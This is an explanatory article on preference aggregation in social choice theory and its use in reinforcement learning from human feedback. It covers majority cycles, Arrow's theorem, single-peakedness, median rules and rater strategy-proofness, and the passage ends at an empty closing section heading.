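# Single-peaked preferences and the consistency of aggregating many raters' judgments

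## What does it mean for many raters' preferences to be aggregated coherently?

Preference aggregation turns several people's rankings of the same options into one collective ranking or choice. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, grew out of work on elections and committees. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on it in eighteenth-century France, and the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Developers of large language models now face a version of the same task when they ask many people which of two answers is better and train a system on the replies, since the people often disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that social choice theory should guide developers in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

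The main difficulty is that a group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each rater's preferences are consistent. One majority may favour option a over b, another b over c, and a third c over a. The best-known condition that rules this out is single-peakedness, which requires, roughly, that all raters judge the options by their positions on one common line.

### Raters, rankings and majorities

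A rater is a person or AI system whose preferences someone collects. A response is one of the options under comparison, such as one answer to a prompt. Social choice theorists call these voters and alternatives. A ranking orders the responses from best to worst without ties. It is complete, meaning that it orders every pair of responses, and transitive, meaning that a rater who puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. There are 6 possible rankings of three responses and 120 of five. A profile is the list of all raters' rankings of the same responses.

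The majority relation puts response a above response b when more than half the raters rank a above b. A response that beats every other response in this way is a Condorcet winner. With an even number of raters, some pairs may tie, so *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) also defines a weak Condorcet winner, which beats or ties with every other response.

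Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority relation need not form a ranking. Three raters and three responses are enough:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, so a beats b by 2 to 1. Raters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so b beats c by 2 to 1. Raters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so c beats a by 2 to 1, although transitivity would require a to rank above c. This is a majority cycle, and the profile has no Condorcet winner, since each response loses to one of the others.

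Adding raters does not necessarily remove the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same case for a group of any size split into equal thirds, where two thirds of the group agree on every pair. The cycle also does not come from narrow votes or careless raters.

A cycle makes the outcome depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose a developer runs a knockout contest on the profile above. If a meets b first, a advances but loses to c, so c wins the contest. Starting with b against c makes a the winner, and starting with a against c makes b the winner, so whoever sets the schedule picks the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) traces this point to Arrow, who defended transitivity because a collective choice should not depend on the path to it, and to the economist Charles Plott, who made the idea precise in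 1973.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might do better. Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could take a profile and return a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile, whatever the raters happen to prefer.
- Unanimity: if every rater prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
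- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of a and b depends only on how the raters order a and b, and not on where they place c.
- No dictator: no single rater's preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

With three or more responses and at least two raters, no such rule exists. Majority voting meets all four conditions but fails because it sometimes returns a cycle instead of a ranking.

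Independence is the least intuitive of the conditions, and most familiar voting methods break it. One is the Borda count, which scores each response by the number of comparisons it wins, summed over all raters and rival responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 raters and four responses. Eight raters rank them z, x, y, w, six rank them x, z, w, y, and the last ranks them y, x, z, w. Response z has 37 wins and x has 36, so z comes first. (The encyclopedia also gives one point for last place, which adds 15 to every total.) Now the last rater switches to x, y, w, z. This rater ranked x above z both times, so nobody has changed their mind about x against z. Yet x now has 37 wins and z has 36, so x comes first, even though eight of the 15 raters still rank z first.

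Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can handle every profile, but not how often a rule will fail. The demand for an unrestricted domain is therefore an obvious one to relax. Sometimes a developer or an election official knows beforehand that certain profiles will not arise. Arrow himself made this allowance for people who care only about their own consumption. If they are dividing a pie, nobody needs a rule for the case where someone wants a smaller slice. A restricted domain limits which rankings, or which combinations of rankings, may occur. For example, if two members of a panel of three always share a ranking, majority voting always returns that ranking and never cycles.

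Single-peakedness requires much less agreement than that. It still excludes the three-rater cycle because, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, no left-to-right order of a, b and c makes all three rankings single-peaked.

A restriction on raters' preferences has to apply to every part of the set of responses. Typical proofs of results like Arrow's need only three responses that the raters might rank in any order, so if one such trio exists, restricting how raters rank the other responses doesn't avoid the result.

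The other common solution is to give up independence and let preferences about c affect the order of a and b. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of work after Arrow for anyone who has only rankings and wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. This allows many rules, which do not all produce the same result.

### How comparisons train an AI system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first show raters pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives any response a single numerical score. Finally, they tune the language model so that its responses earn high scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

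The fitting step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe as the standard. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The chance that a rater prefers a to b is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The probability that a rater chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the loss for each comparison as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response one point above the other, and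 about 1.31 if it scored it one point below.

These data are much sparser than an election's. Dai and Fleisig (2024) list the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. Voters normally rank a fixed slate of candidates, while each rater sees a small subset of the responses and each response reaches a small subset of the raters. The raters may not represent the wider population. The goal is to score responses that no rater has seen, rather than to pick a winner from the slate. So a developer almost never has a complete ranking from every rater, and the raters' preferences can contain a majority cycle that a person inspecting the data would not notice.

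One score per response cannot reproduce such a cycle. To match the three-rater example, the scores would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c), and r(c) > r(a). The first two inequalities imply r(a) > r(c), which contradicts the third. More data or a larger network would not help, because the ordering of numbers is always transitive.

Suppose the developer collects every comparison from the three raters in equal numbers and fits the model to them. Starting from equal scores, raising the score of a improves the fit to its comparisons with b but worsens the fit to its comparisons with c by slightly more. The same reasoning applies to b and c. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score, and the model predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the raters agree on each.

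Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. If there are no cycles or ties, one can rank the responses so that each beats all those below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will match the majority on every pair. This result covers which response wins each comparison, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry formula also constrains the margins. If 73% of choices favour a over b and 73% favour b over c, a model that matches those rates must predict about 88% for a over c, whatever the raters think.

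A reward model always produces a ranking because it gives each option a numerical score. By Arrow's theorem, if raters may hold any preferences, the model must violate one of Arrow's other conditions. In practice, it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since comparisons with c affect the scores of a and b. This makes training similar to the Borda count, a link that Dai and Fleisig credit to earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

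### Four meanings of "consistent"

When someone calls a set of preference data consistent, the claim might be any of these:

- Each rater is transitive.
- The majority relation is transitive, so it forms a ranking. This is what "coherent" means for a collective result.
- A Condorcet winner exists.
- Different aggregation rules give the same answer.

A developer can learn little about whether a group's preferences are consistent by checking each rater separately. In Condorcet's example, every rater's preferences are transitive but the majority's are not. Conversely, if four raters share a ranking and a fifth gives circular answers, the majority relation follows the four and is transitive. Individual circularity does occur, and Huang and colleagues cite work on it going back to Amos Tversky in 1969. But it is a different problem from circularity in the majority and has different remedies, and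 the classical theorems on restricted domains exclude it by assuming that each rater has a ranking.

Having a Condorcet winner is a weaker condition than having a coherent majority relation. If we add a fourth response d to the three-rater profile and every rater ranks it first, d beats each of the others by 3 to 0, but a, b and c still form a cycle below it. A developer who wants only the best response can ignore that cycle, but a reward model has to score every response, including those in the cycle, so the existence of a winner is not enough for training.

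The existence of a weak Condorcet winner is also fragile. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which two raters rank the responses a, b, c, a third ranks them b, c, a, and a fourth ranks them c, a, b. Response a is a weak Condorcet winner because it beats b by 3 to 1 and ties with c. Removing one of the two raters who agree leaves Condorcet's cycle. Single-peaked profiles avoid this problem because they stay single-peaked when any raters or responses are removed.

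Agreement between rules is a separate matter again. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate it with 23 voters:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 4 | a, c, b |
| 9 | b, c, a |
| 4 | c, a, b |
| 2 | c, b, a |

The Borda count gives c 25 points, b 24 and a 20, so its ranking is c, b, a. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places and then counts again. Response c has 6 first places against 8 for a and 9 for b, so it is eliminated. Four of its supporters' votes go to a and two to b, so a wins by 12 to 11 and the ranking is a, b, c. Ranked pairs starts from the majority votes, in which a beats b by 12 to 11, b beats c by 13 to 10, and c beats a by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest, a over b, and returns b, c, a. Each response comes first under one of the three rules, all of which are in serious use or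 have serious defenders.

Rules can disagree even without a cycle like the one in that example. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of voters rank the options x, y, z, 33% rank them y, z, x, and 33% rank them z, y, x. The majority relation is coherent, with y above z by 67 to 33 and both above x by 66 to 34. But plurality rule, which counts only first places, ranks x first.

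## What are single-peaked preferences, and why do they prevent majority cycles?

The three groups in the plurality example disagree about which option is best, yet their majority relation forms a ranking because their preferences share a pattern. If x, y and z are placed on a line in that order, every voter has a favourite somewhere on the line and likes the other options less the further they lie from it. In 1948, Black published the discovery that this pattern rules out majority cycles. He had rediscovered the cycles earlier that decade and, according to the book chapter *Black’s Single-Peakedness Condition*, was looking for a way to avoid them. Arrow then included the condition in his 1951 book as a case in which his theorem does not apply.

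### The definition

An axis is a left-to-right order of the responses. Write a ◁ b when a lies to the left of b, and call a rater's favourite response the rater's peak, p. A ranking is single-peaked on the axis if, for every two responses a and b,

$$\text{if } p \triangleleft b \triangleleft a \ \text{ or } \ a \triangleleft b \triangleleft p, \ \text{ then } b \succ a.$$

When two responses lie on the same side of a rater's peak, the rater prefers the one nearer the peak. A profile is single-peaked if every rater's preferences are single-peaked along the same axis.

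Elkind and colleagues trace this wording to Black and a second one to Arrow. In Arrow's version, no ranking has a valley, meaning that no rater likes both a and c better than b when b lies between them on the axis. The two versions are equivalent. If a ranking has a valley at b, the peak lies to one side of b, and the rater prefers a response on the other side, further from the peak, to b. This breaks Black's rule. Conversely, if a ranking breaks Black's rule, the rater prefers some response to one that lies between it and the peak. The rater also prefers the peak to that nearer response, so the ranking has a valley there.

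You can also check a ranking quickly by reading it from the top and seeing whether each new response is directly next to the stretch of the axis already covered. If a politician ranks income tax rates of 20% first, 70% second and 40% third, the ranking fails at the second step, because 40% lies between 20% and 70%. Elkind and colleagues use this example to show how odd a violation can look when the options are quantities.

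A rater with single-peaked preferences whose peak is in the middle may rank either neighbour second, since the two lie on opposite sides of the peak. The definition depends only on the order of the options along the axis, not on the distances between them. A rater who always wants more of the quality also has single-peaked preferences, with the peak at the end of the axis.

All the raters' rankings must be single-peaked on the same axis. Any ranking is single-peaked on some axis, such as the one that lists the responses from that rater's best to worst, so the condition would rule nothing out if each rater could have a different axis. No single axis fits all three of Condorcet's raters, because each of a, b and c comes last for one of them, and only the two responses at the ends of an axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking.

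The peaks may fall anywhere, and two raters may hold exactly opposite rankings. Arrow discussed the condition under the heading of similarity as a basis for social judgments. According to *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019), his view was that people must place the options in the same way but need not rank them the same.

### Five raters and five lengths

Suppose a developer has five answers to one question, A to E, running from the briefest to the longest. Five raters rank them:

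| Rater | Ranking, best to worst | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A |
| 2 | B, A, C, D, E | B |
| 3 | C, D, B, E, A | C |
| 4 | D, C, E, B, A | D |
| 5 | E, D, C, B, A | E |

Every ranking is single-peaked on the axis A, B, C, D, E. Rater 4, for example, ranks the responses D, C, E, B, A, so each response after the first is next to one already ranked. Raters 1 and 5 hold opposite rankings, which are both single-peaked only on this axis and its mirror image. The developer could therefore have recovered the order from the rankings without knowing that the responses differed in length.

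The next table shows how many of the five raters prefer the response in the row to the one in the column.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |

C beats every other response, so it is the Condorcet winner. D beats all but C, B beats E and A, and E beats A. The majority order is C, D, B, E, A, with no cycle, although seven of the ten contests are decided 3 to 2. Each response has exactly one first place, so first places alone would not have helped the developer choose between them.

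### Why the median peak wins

C is the median peak, because two raters have their peaks to its left and two to its right. Black proved that with an odd number of raters the median peak always wins. Suppose n raters are lined up by their peaks from left to right, and let c be the peak of the middle rater, number (n + 1)/2.

1. Take any response a to the left of c.
2. The middle rater and everyone further along the line have their peaks at c or to the right of it.
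3. For each of these raters, c is either the peak itself or lies between a and the peak. Either way the rater prefers c to a.
4. These raters number (n + 1)/2, which is more than half, so c beats a.
5. If a lies to the right of c instead, the same argument works with the middle rater and everyone earlier in the line.

In the example, C beats A and B with the votes of raters 3, 4 and 5, and beats D and E with the votes of raters 1, 2 and 3. The proof uses only the peak and single-peaked shape of each ranking, so anyone who knows the axis can find the winner by asking each rater for a favourite and taking the middle answer.

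The peaks alone don't determine the rest of the majority order. If rater 3 keeps C as the favourite but now ranks the responses C, B, D, A, E, all five peaks stay the same and C still wins. But B now beats D and A now beats E, so the majority order becomes C, B, D, A, E.

### Why the rest of the order cannot cycle

A Condorcet winner at the top does not rule out a cycle further down, so transitivity needs its own proof. Suppose the number of raters is odd and the majority relation contains a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one rater, because two sets that each contain more than half the group must overlap. Now pair up the majorities:

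- Someone belongs to both the majority for a over b and the majority for b over c. That rater ranks the three a, b, c.
- Someone belongs to both the majority for b over c and the majority for c over a. That rater ranks them b, c, a.
- Someone belongs to both the majority for c over a and the majority for a over b. That rater ranks them c, a, b.

These are Condorcet's three rankings, so every cycle of three responses contains his example, and each response comes last of the three for some rater. But one response lies between the other two on the axis, and no rater can rank it last because that would make a valley in the rater's preferences, so the cycle can't exist.

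Ruling out cycles of three is enough to rule out all majority cycles. With an odd number of raters, no contest ends in a tie, so if a beats b and b beats c, then either a beats c or the three form a cycle. Since they cannot form a cycle, a beats c. Majority preference is therefore transitive, which excludes longer cycles as well.

The proof uses the shared axis only to show that every trio of responses includes one that no rater ranks last of the three. Later theorists generalized this into a condition called value restriction.

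Elkind and colleagues give a second proof, which shows how to build the majority order. The median peak goes first and is then removed from every ranking. The shortened rankings are still single-peaked, so the new median peak goes second, and so on. In the five-rater example, C goes first. Without C, the raters' peaks are A, B, D, D and E, so D comes second. Without D they are A, B, B, E and E, so B comes third. Without B they are A, A, E, E and E, so E comes fourth and A last.

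The middle rater can change from stage to stage, so the majority order need not match any rater's own ranking, although in this example it matches rater 3's. Elkind and colleagues give a case with three raters who rank four responses a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d. The majority order is b, c, a, d, which none of them holds. It is still single-peaked on the same axis as the raters' rankings, and they prove that this is always true for an odd number of raters.

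Both proofs require every rater's ranking to be single-peaked along the axis, and one exception can make the result fail. Suppose rater 3 likes extremes and ranks the five answers E, A, D, B, C, with the full treatment first, the one-line answer second and the medium-length answer last. Then A beats C, C beats E and E beats A, each by 3 to 2. B and D also lose at least one contest each, so there is no Condorcet winner.

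An exception doesn't always produce a cycle. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a coherent majority order, but they aren't necessary for one. If rater 1 holds that unusual ranking and rater 3 keeps the original one, A, C and E each come last for someone, so the profile is still not single-peaked on any axis. But the majority order is D, C, E, B, A, which has no cycle.

### Even numbers of raters and ties

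With an even number of raters there are two middle peaks. If they coincide, that response is still a Condorcet winner. If they differ, both peaks and every response between them are weak Condorcet winners, and no response beats all the others. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, six raters on the axis a, b, c, d, e have peaks at a, a, b, d, d and e. The middle peaks are b and d, so b, c and d all tie with one another, even though c is nobody's favourite. According to the summary of Black's proof in Vlek's *Duncan Black* (2009), Black let the committee's chair decide between the two middle peaks.

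Strict majorities still cannot cycle. If a beats b and b beats c, then a must beat c. The same overlap argument proves this. It also rules out a tie between a and c, because any group of exactly half the raters must share at least one member with any group of more than half.

Majority ties may not be transitive, even when every rater's preferences are single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two raters, one of whom ranks three responses c, a, b and the other b, c, a. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis b, c, a. Response a ties with b, and b ties with c. If ties were transitive, a and c would also tie, but both raters prefer c to a. A developer who turned these results into scores would have to give all three responses the same score to preserve the two ties, and would lose the only comparison on which the raters agree.

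A standard solution is to add a phantom voter, an invented rater whose ranking is single-peaked on the same axis and stays the same whatever the real raters report. The total is then odd, so Black's result applies. In the two-rater example, adding a phantom with the ranking c, b, a yields the majority order c, b, a. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced phantom voters in 1980 while studying rules that give voters no reason to misreport their preferences. The method isn't neutral, because whoever chooses the phantom's ranking settles the ties. A phantom with the ranking b, c, a would have put b first.

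Ties can also occur with an odd number of raters if raters may call two responses equally good. A rater who does so is not counted for that pair, which can leave an even number of votes.

### How much the condition excludes

To count the rankings that fit a fixed axis, we can fill in a ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, because putting any other response there would make a valley. The next-to-last place must then go to one of the two ends of what remains. Each step offers two choices until a single response is left for the top, so m responses allow 2^(m−1) rankings. Without any restriction there are m! rankings, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m.

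| Responses | Single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis | All rankings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 120 | 13% |
| 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 0.07% |

With three responses, single-peakedness rules out only the two rankings that put the middle response last. With nine, it rules out all but about one ranking in 1,400, and every rater's ranking has to fit the same axis. If five raters ranked five responses at random, the chance that all five rankings fitted a given axis would be about 1 in 24,000. There are 60 different axes, counting mirror images as one, so the chance that the rankings fitted any axis would be below 0.3%.

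Real raters don't choose at random, so these figures don't estimate how often single-peakedness holds, but they show that a large profile is very unlikely to satisfy the condition by chance. If many raters' rankings of nine responses all fit one axis, the raters are almost certainly responding to something they have in common. The table also shows why we can infer little about nine responses from results for three. Adding the mth response doubles the number of permitted rankings but multiplies the number of possible rankings by m.

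### Where a common axis is plausible

Black expected single peaks in "some important practical problems", and Vlek's leading case is numerical quantities such as the legal school-leaving age. Tax rates, prices and thermostat settings are similar. People disagree about the right amount, but they agree on which of two amounts is larger, and most of them like an amount less the further it is from their ideal. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, single-peaked profiles arise naturally when everybody cares about the same feature of the options, even if they disagree about the best level of it.

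Some judgments about a language model's responses have this form. Length is the clearest case, since anyone can see which of two summaries is longer, and a reader can find a summary too short or too long. Formality is similar for a letter or an email. Caution is a plausible axis for answers about combining two medicines, which might range from a direct answer, through answers with more and more warnings, to a refusal.

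Preferences may not be single-peaked even on these axes. Some raters may find a half-answer to the medical question worse than either extreme, because a full answer informs the patient and a refusal at least sends the patient to a pharmacist, while a half-answer does neither. Their preferences have a valley in the middle, even though they agree with everyone else about which answer is more cautious.

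Many other judgments have no obvious line along which to place the options. Raters who choose between a limerick, a sonnet and a haiku, or between three jokes on different subjects, are not choosing an amount of anything. Factual accuracy can also fail to provide a shared line, though this is less obvious. If raters agree on which answers are more accurate and care about nothing else, they all give the same ranking and there is no conflict to resolve. If they disagree about the facts, they place the answers in different orders and no longer share a line.

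The most common obstacle is that responses differ in several ways at once. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's conclusion does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. Two answers sampled freely from a language model will usually differ in length, tone, accuracy and content, and one rater may attend to length while another attends to tone. A common axis is much more plausible when the developer has written or selected the responses to vary in only one respect.

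The axis can also differ between prompts, because Black's theorem applies to one set of responses at a time. Raters could judge answers to one prompt by length and answers to another by caution, and the majority relation would still have no cycles within each set.

### Which of Arrow's conditions is given up

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow suggested how to get around his own theorem. He wrote that majority voting is an unsatisfactory way to determine what a society prefers unless some prior assumption can exclude the "trouble-breeding individual preference patterns". He wanted to keep his other requirements and refused to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, so the only condition left to relax was that the method work for a wide range of individual rankings.

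Single-peakedness relaxes only the unrestricted domain condition. Suppose we fix an axis, admit only profiles that are single-peaked on it, and let an odd number of raters decide each pair by majority vote. The other conditions still hold. The result is always a ranking, by the transitivity proof, and majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence on any profile. No rater is a dictator, provided the admitted profiles are varied enough that each rater is sometimes in the minority.

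The last condition needs the proviso because, under Arrow's definition, a rater who held the median position in every admissible profile and always agreed with the majority would count as a dictator despite having no special power. For an even number of raters, adding a phantom voter restores all the conditions.

Because the theorem gives up unrestricted domain, majority voting is safe from cycles only if there is good reason to expect single-peaked rankings before collecting them. If that expectation is wrong, the vote may produce a cycle. The theorem also does not extend to every other voting rule. In the plurality example, the median peak is y, but x still wins because it has the most first places.

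## Does single-peakedness stop raters gaining from misreporting?

The results so far assume that raters report honestly, but a false report can sometimes get a rater a better outcome. In the Borda example with 15 raters, suppose the last rater's true ranking is y, x, z, w. An honest report makes z win, while reporting x, y, w, z makes x win, and this rater prefers x to z. A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

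Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from the raters' rankings without using chance. If raters may hold any ranking and at least three responses can win, the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular rater's favourite always wins. Like Arrow's theorem, this one needs an unrestricted domain, and other strategy-proof rules exist when preferences are single-peaked.

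### Why the median resists false reports and the mean does not

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters score a response from 0 to 10 and the developer wants a single score. The raters' honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The options are now the possible final scores, which lie on an obvious axis, and each rater wants the final score to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

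If the developer takes the mean, the score is 5 when all raters report honestly. The first rater can lower it to 4, closer to the 3 they think is right, by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the score is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0.

The other two raters can also manipulate the mean. If they expect the 0, each can report 9, which brings the mean to 6. None of the three can then gain by changing their report, but none of the recorded ratings (0, 9 and 9) is anyone's real opinion.

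If an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences and their reports are aggregated by taking the median, no rater can gain by misreporting. When a rater's peak is below the median, any other report at or below the median leaves the median unchanged, and a report above it either leaves the median unchanged or moves it up, further from the rater's peak. The same argument works in reverse for a rater whose peak is above the median. A rater whose peak is the median already has the best possible outcome.

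This argument also covers a choice between responses. In the example of five answers of different lengths, the peaks were A, B, C, D and E, and C won. Rater 1, who prefers the briefest answer, gets C by reporting A, B or C, and gets D by reporting D or E. Rater 1 likes D less than C, so misreporting does not help.

Raters don't have to measure distance the same way on both sides of their peak, because a false report can never move the median to the other side of the peak. Groups cannot gain by coordinating their reports either. Elkind and colleagues credit Moulin with proving that, on a single-peaked domain, any rule that resists manipulation by individuals also resists manipulation by groups.

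The developer should fix the axis before collecting the rankings. If the developer works out the axis from the rankings instead, a false ranking could change the axis or leave no axis that fits all the rankings.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

The median is one of a family of strategy-proof rules, which Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described completely. He considered rules in which each of n raters reports only a peak on a fixed axis, and he added two conditions to strategy-proofness. The rule must be anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter who sent in which report. It must also be efficient, meaning that it never picks an outcome when another is better for some raters and worse for none. A rule meets all three conditions if and only if there are n − 1 fixed values α such that the outcome is always

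$$f(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \text{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\ \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1})$$

The fixed values are phantom votes, the same device that breaks ties for an even number of raters. The designer chooses them before seeing any reports. They give raters no new way to manipulate the outcome, because a phantom affects each rater in the same way as another rater's unchanging report. The mean cannot be written as a median of the reports and fixed values, so by Moulin's theorem it is not strategy-proof.

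Suppose three raters' honest ratings are 3, 6 and 8. With three raters there are two phantoms, and their positions decide what kind of rule results:

| Phantoms | All five values in order | Outcome | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 3, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 3, 6, 8 | 3 | Takes the lowest rating |
| 10 and 10 | 3, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 8 | Takes the highest rating |
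| 5 and 5 | 3, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | Stays at 5 unless all raters are on the same side of it |

A developer who scores responses for safety might set two phantoms at 0, so that a single worried rater can keep the score low. The rater who gave an 8 cannot raise the result above 3 by reporting 10. The rater who gave a 3 could lower the result by reporting a lower score, but already has the score they want.

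Efficiency limits the number of phantoms to n − 1. Elkind and colleagues note that without this condition, the anonymous strategy-proof rules whose outcome depends only on the peaks have n + 1 phantoms. With three raters, there would be four phantoms. If the designer put all four at 5, the outcome would be 5 even when every rater wanted 8, and the rule would be strategy-proof only because the raters' reports could not change the outcome.

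Rating forms usually allow only whole numbers or a few labelled steps. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Weymark (2011) proved versions of Moulin's results for any subset of the real line, so they also cover a five-point scale.

### When raters want something other than a score near their own

Conitzer and colleagues say the median is strategy-proof if a rater's only goal is to move it closer to their own rating. As shown above, single-peaked preferences over the final score are enough to guarantee this. But raters can easily have other goals.

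Some raters may dislike the middle of the scale. Suppose three raters report how cautious a medical answer should be, and two of them report 6 and 9. The third thinks 3 is ideal but considers a half-answer at 6 worse than a near-refusal at 9. An honest report of 3 gives a median of 6, while a false report of 9 gives a median of 9, so the third rater gains by misreporting.

A more common problem is that raters may care only about which of two responses scores higher, not about the scores themselves. Suppose a rater thinks response x deserves a 6 and response y a 5. The other two raters give x a 5 and a 9, and give y a 7 and an 8. If the rater reports honestly, the median is 6 for x and 7 for y, so y wins. If the rater reports 8 for x instead, its median rises to 8 and x wins. The rater gets the result they wanted, even though x's score is now further from the one they think is right. Raters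 could plausibly have this motive in training, because developers tune the language model towards whichever responses score highest.

The theorem also assumes one report per rater. If the rater who gave a 3 in Conitzer and colleagues' example opens two more accounts and reports 3 from each, the values are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls from 6 to 3. Social choice theorists call resistance to this kind of manipulation false-name-proofness. It matters most when a developer collects feedback from the public online.

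### Strategic raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Standard RLHF does not take the median of raters' judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF's similarity to the Borda count can give raters an incentive to misreport. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage misreporting could do and what would have to be given up to prevent it.

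In their model, each of k raters compares n pairs of responses. A rater's true reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater answers as if they had different weights. Raters care about what the trained system does, not about the intermediate scores. The developer wants to maximize the raters' average reward.

One of their examples has two responses and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only warmth, so a is worth 1/2 to each of them, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. If both report honestly, the system picks a, because its total is 1 and b's is 3/4. But suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they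 like detail. Rater 1's reported value for a falls to zero, which lowers a's total to 1/2, and the system picks b. Rater 1 gains a quarter of a unit of value and rater 2 loses half a unit.

Misreporting can do much more damage. In another of their examples, one rater claims to care only about a feature that nobody values, and the system picks a response that is worth almost nothing to that rater and nothing to anyone else. The rater still gains slightly, because the response chosen under honest reporting would have been worth nothing to them.

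Preventing all such lies can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategy-proof training method must in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the best achievable average reward, however many comparisons it collects. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one rater or always choose between the same two responses. Suppose it follows one rater, whose favourite response is worthless to everyone else. If that rater's second choice is nearly as good for them and is everyone else's favourite, then with ten raters the system delivers about a tenth of the average reward it could have.

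As with voting, the way out is to restrict the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works in four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights separately, choosing the weights that make that rater's recorded choices most likely.
2. Put a margin of error around each rater's weights.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
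4. Choose the behaviour whose worst average result under any of these medians is best.

If raters could state their weights exactly, honesty would always be a best strategy. Estimation error leaves a small incentive to lie. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons collected from each rater, so quadrupling n halves the bound.

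This guarantee needs strong assumptions. The developer must know the relevant features, rewards must be weighted sums of them, and each rater's comparisons must vary enough to reveal how that rater weighs every feature. The most demanding assumption is that the system can set each feature's average level independently of the others. The best behaviour then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one, so each feature is decided by a separate vote between more and less of it. Real features are often linked. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. The detail and warmth example depends on such a link, because the system could not combine b's detail with a's warmth.

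Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the algorithm approaches the best average reward as raters and comparisons increase. They assume the median weight is close to the average when there are many raters. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. If 30% of raters give a feature a weight of +10 and 70% give it −1, the average is +2.3 and the median is −1, however many raters there are.

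### Voting on one comparison at a time

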